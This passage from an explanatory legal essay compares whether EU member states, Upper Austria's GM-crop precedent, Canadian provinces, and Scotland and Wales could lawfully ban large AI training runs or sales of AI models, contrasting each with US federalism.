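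National authorities can also enforce other EU laws against AI companies. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. In September 2025 Italy passed its own AI law, which makes harmful deepfakes a crime, but legislators wrote it to fit within the AI Act.

### Two bans in Ireland

If Ireland adopted the sales ban, with its threshold of 10^27 operations, the ban would very likely fail because it would keep out a product that EU law allows. The AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk, but it doesn't forbid selling the model.

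An Irish training ban would have a better chance. The first recital mentions development, but Article 2 excludes development before a product reaches the market, and a recital can't override an article. Ireland could therefore argue that the EU has left training unregulated. A developer would answer that the ban violates its treaty right to do business across the EU. That right works somewhat like the dormant Commerce Clause, although European judges generally require a stronger justification. Ireland would have to show that its ban served a legitimate aim, such as public security, and didn't restrict business more than necessary. The Court of Justice has rejected the argument that a country can avoid this review just by calling something a national security matter.

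This is nearly the reverse of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft in Congress that would block state bans on training but let states regulate much of deployment.

EU law binds regions and cities as it binds national governments, so Barcelona couldn't adopt the city ban if Spain couldn't. Barcelona could still refuse to use AI in its own operations. Gill-Pedro argues that a public body's decision not to deploy a system falls outside EU law. The argument relies on a broad reading of a 1993 case about shops selling goods at a loss, but the conclusion makes sense because the AI Act doesn't oblige anyone to use AI. Cities also keep control of land use. In 2019, Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer paused new data centers for about a year.

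### Upper Austria's ban on modified crops

The EU has rejected one region's attempt to ban a technology the region considered unsafe. In January 2003, the parliament of Upper Austria, one of Austria's nine provinces, passed a three-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, according to GMWatch's *European court overrules ban on GM crops* (2005). The province wanted to protect organic and traditional farms from contamination, as CORDIS's *Commission rejects GMO ban in Upper Austria* reported.

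The EU had harmonized the rules on releasing genetically modified organisms in 2001, so Austria needed an exemption. It applied in March 2003 under a treaty clause with strict conditions. These included new scientific evidence and a problem specific to the country, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission rejects request to establish a temporary ban* (2003). The problem also had to have arisen after the EU adopted its rules.

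The Commission refused on September 2, 2003, after the European Food Safety Authority found no new evidence to support a ban. Austria and the province sued. They argued that the Commission had denied them a hearing, given inadequate reasons, misapplied the treaty clause and ignored the precautionary principle, which lets governments act before the science is certain. The Court of First Instance ruled against them in 2005. According to the environmental news site edie, Austria failed to prove that it had distinctive ecosystems requiring separate risk assessments. The Court of Justice dismissed an appeal on September 13, 2007, according to a case summary from the UN Environment Programme.

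A country that wanted an exemption from the AI Act would have to use the same clause, now Article 114(5) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its evidence must concern the environment or the working environment, and a runaway AI system doesn't fit either category well. It would be even harder to show that the problem is specific to that country. Dave Rollo has called superintelligence a deadly risk for everyone, but an Irish application based on that argument would fail because a danger to everyone isn't specific to Ireland.

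### The opt-out of 2015

Legislators eventually gave Austria's side much of what it wanted. On the day of the 2005 ruling, the campaign group Friends of the Earth Europe called for an EU law that would let regions ban modified crops. Ten years later the EU passed Directive 2015/412, which lets member countries ban such crops in all or part of their territory even after the EU has approved them. By October 2015, nineteen countries had done so for at least some of their land. The United Kingdom, then still a member, did so for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland but not for England.

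A country that bans a crop under the directive may cite farm policy, land use or economic effects, but its reasons can't conflict with the EU's assessment of environmental risk. California similarly had to defend its nuclear moratorium on economic rather than safety grounds.

The directive covers growing crops but not selling them. The Commission also proposed letting countries ban the use of modified food and animal feed, but the European Parliament rejected the proposal in October 2015. A similar compromise on AI would let Ireland forbid large training runs but not the sale of models trained elsewhere. That would suit a country worried about its power grid but do much less for one worried about superintelligence, because a model trained in France can run in Ireland the next day, whereas a crop mostly affects the land around it.

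### Canada's two lists

Canada's constitution gives one list of subjects to the federal Parliament and another to the provinces, with most subjects on only one list. AI is on neither, so judges decide what a law is mainly about and assign it to a subject. The provinces control "property and civil rights", which covers most contracts and business regulation. Parliament controls criminal law and trade between provinces, and has a residual power to legislate for "peace, order and good government".

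The national concern branch of that residual power lets Parliament regulate a matter that affects the whole country. The Supreme Court of Canada relied on this branch in 2021 when it voted 6 to 3 to uphold a national minimum price on carbon. The matter must be distinct from what provinces ordinarily regulate, and one province's failure to act must threaten serious harm to the others. The effect on provincial power must also be acceptable. A federal limit on very large training runs seems to fit, since a system that escaped from Alberta could do damage in Quebec. A federal claim to regulate all of AI would probably be too broad.

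Provinces also have good arguments for their own restrictions. In *Murray-Hall v. Quebec* (2023), the Court unanimously let Quebec ban growing cannabis at home, although federal law didn't prohibit growing up to four plants. But provinces can't pass criminal law. In *R. v. Morgentaler* (1993), the Court struck down Nova Scotia's ban on private abortion clinics because the province was really trying to suppress abortion as a wrong. A training ban in Ontario that simply declared large models a public danger and punished their makers might fail for the same reason. Quebec's rule survived partly because it supported a provincial system of licensed cannabis sales, so Ontario would do better to put its limit inside a licensing scheme for data centers or AI businesses.

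A sales ban in Ontario would face a weaker commerce challenge than one in Indiana. In *R. v. Comeau* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld New Brunswick's limit on alcohol from other provinces, holding that the constitution's free trade clause bars only laws whose main purpose is to restrict trade between provinces.

In Canada, federal law prevails where it conflicts with provincial or local law, but courts don't recognize field preemption. In *Spraytech v. Hudson* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada let a small Quebec town ban the nonessential use of federally approved pesticides, because companies could obey both sets of rules. The town's power came from a provincial statute on the general welfare of its residents. A province can take such power away, as a US state can. Ontario cut Toronto's city council from 47 wards to 25 in the middle of the 2018 election, and the Supreme Court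 allowed it.

Canada's Parliament hasn't used its power over AI much. A federal AI bill died when the session ended in January 2025, and no general statute appears to have replaced it. British Columbia has limited AI projects' access to electricity. In October 2025 it announced that new AI projects would have to compete for 300 megawatts over two years.

### Scotland and Wales

The United Kingdom's Parliament created the Scottish and Welsh legislatures and can override any law they pass. By convention it doesn't normally legislate on matters it has devolved to them without their consent, but courts won't enforce that convention.

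Scotland's parliament may legislate on any subject that the UK Parliament hasn't reserved for itself. The reserved list doesn't mention AI, but it includes product safety, consumer protection, internet services and national security. To decide whether a law concerns a reserved subject, courts look mainly at its purpose. In *Imperial Tobacco v. Lord Advocate* (2012), the UK Supreme Court upheld Scotland's ban on displaying cigarettes in shops because the ban aimed to reduce smoking, not to protect consumers in their dealings with shops. A Scottish ban on selling dangerous AI models would be harder to defend, because its purpose would closely resemble product safety. Scotland has clearer power to refuse planning permission for a data center.

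Even if Scotland has the power to pass a ban, the UK government can sometimes block it. In 2023 a UK minister blocked a Scottish bill on gender recognition because of its effects on UK-wide equality law. The US president has no similar power to block a state bill.

The Internal Market Act 2020 could weaken a ban that survived all this. Its mutual recognition rule generally lets businesses sell goods throughout the UK if they can lawfully sell them in one part of it, whatever the local rules elsewhere. A Scottish ban would remain law, but a shop in Glasgow could still sell a robot containing a very large model if the robot came from England and was legal there. In 2023 Scotland needed an exemption from the act for a deposit scheme that included glass bottles. The UK government offered one only if the scheme excluded glass, and Scotland postponed the scheme.

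The act gives less protection to services, which probably include access to a model over the internet. A company licensed in England doesn't need a similar Scottish license, but that exemption wouldn't cover an outright ban. The ban could still fail if it put companies from elsewhere in the UK at a disadvantage and wasn't reasonably necessary for a purpose such as public safety. Wales would face the same rules.

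After a review in 2025, the UK government kept the act but promised to make exemptions easier to get. In 2024, it had promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but Parliament doesn't appear to have passed any.

### Acting while the higher government is silent

| Higher government | May a lower one act while it is silent? | Position on AI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually yes, because states have the police power | No general federal law, so states may act |
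| European Union | Yes on the internal market, within free movement rules | The EU has acted, so countries have little room, except perhaps on training |
| Canada | Only on provincial subjects | No general federal law; a business rule is safer than a criminal one |
| United Kingdom | Only on subjects that Parliament hasn't reserved | No general law, but reserved subjects cover much of AI |

If the national legislature hasn't passed a law on AI, a U.S. state has more freedom to act than Ontario or Scotland does. Congress and Texas can both regulate training runs, so Texas can do so until Congress displaces its law. If Canadian judges decided that a limit on training runs was really criminal law, Ontario couldn't impose it even if the federal Parliament never legislated on AI.

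The United States is also unusual in having such a strong anti-commandeering rule. Congress couldn't order Texas to set penalties for violating a federal AI law or to appoint authorities to enforce it. The EU's AI Act orders member countries to do both, so the EU can rely on national officials for much of the enforcement.
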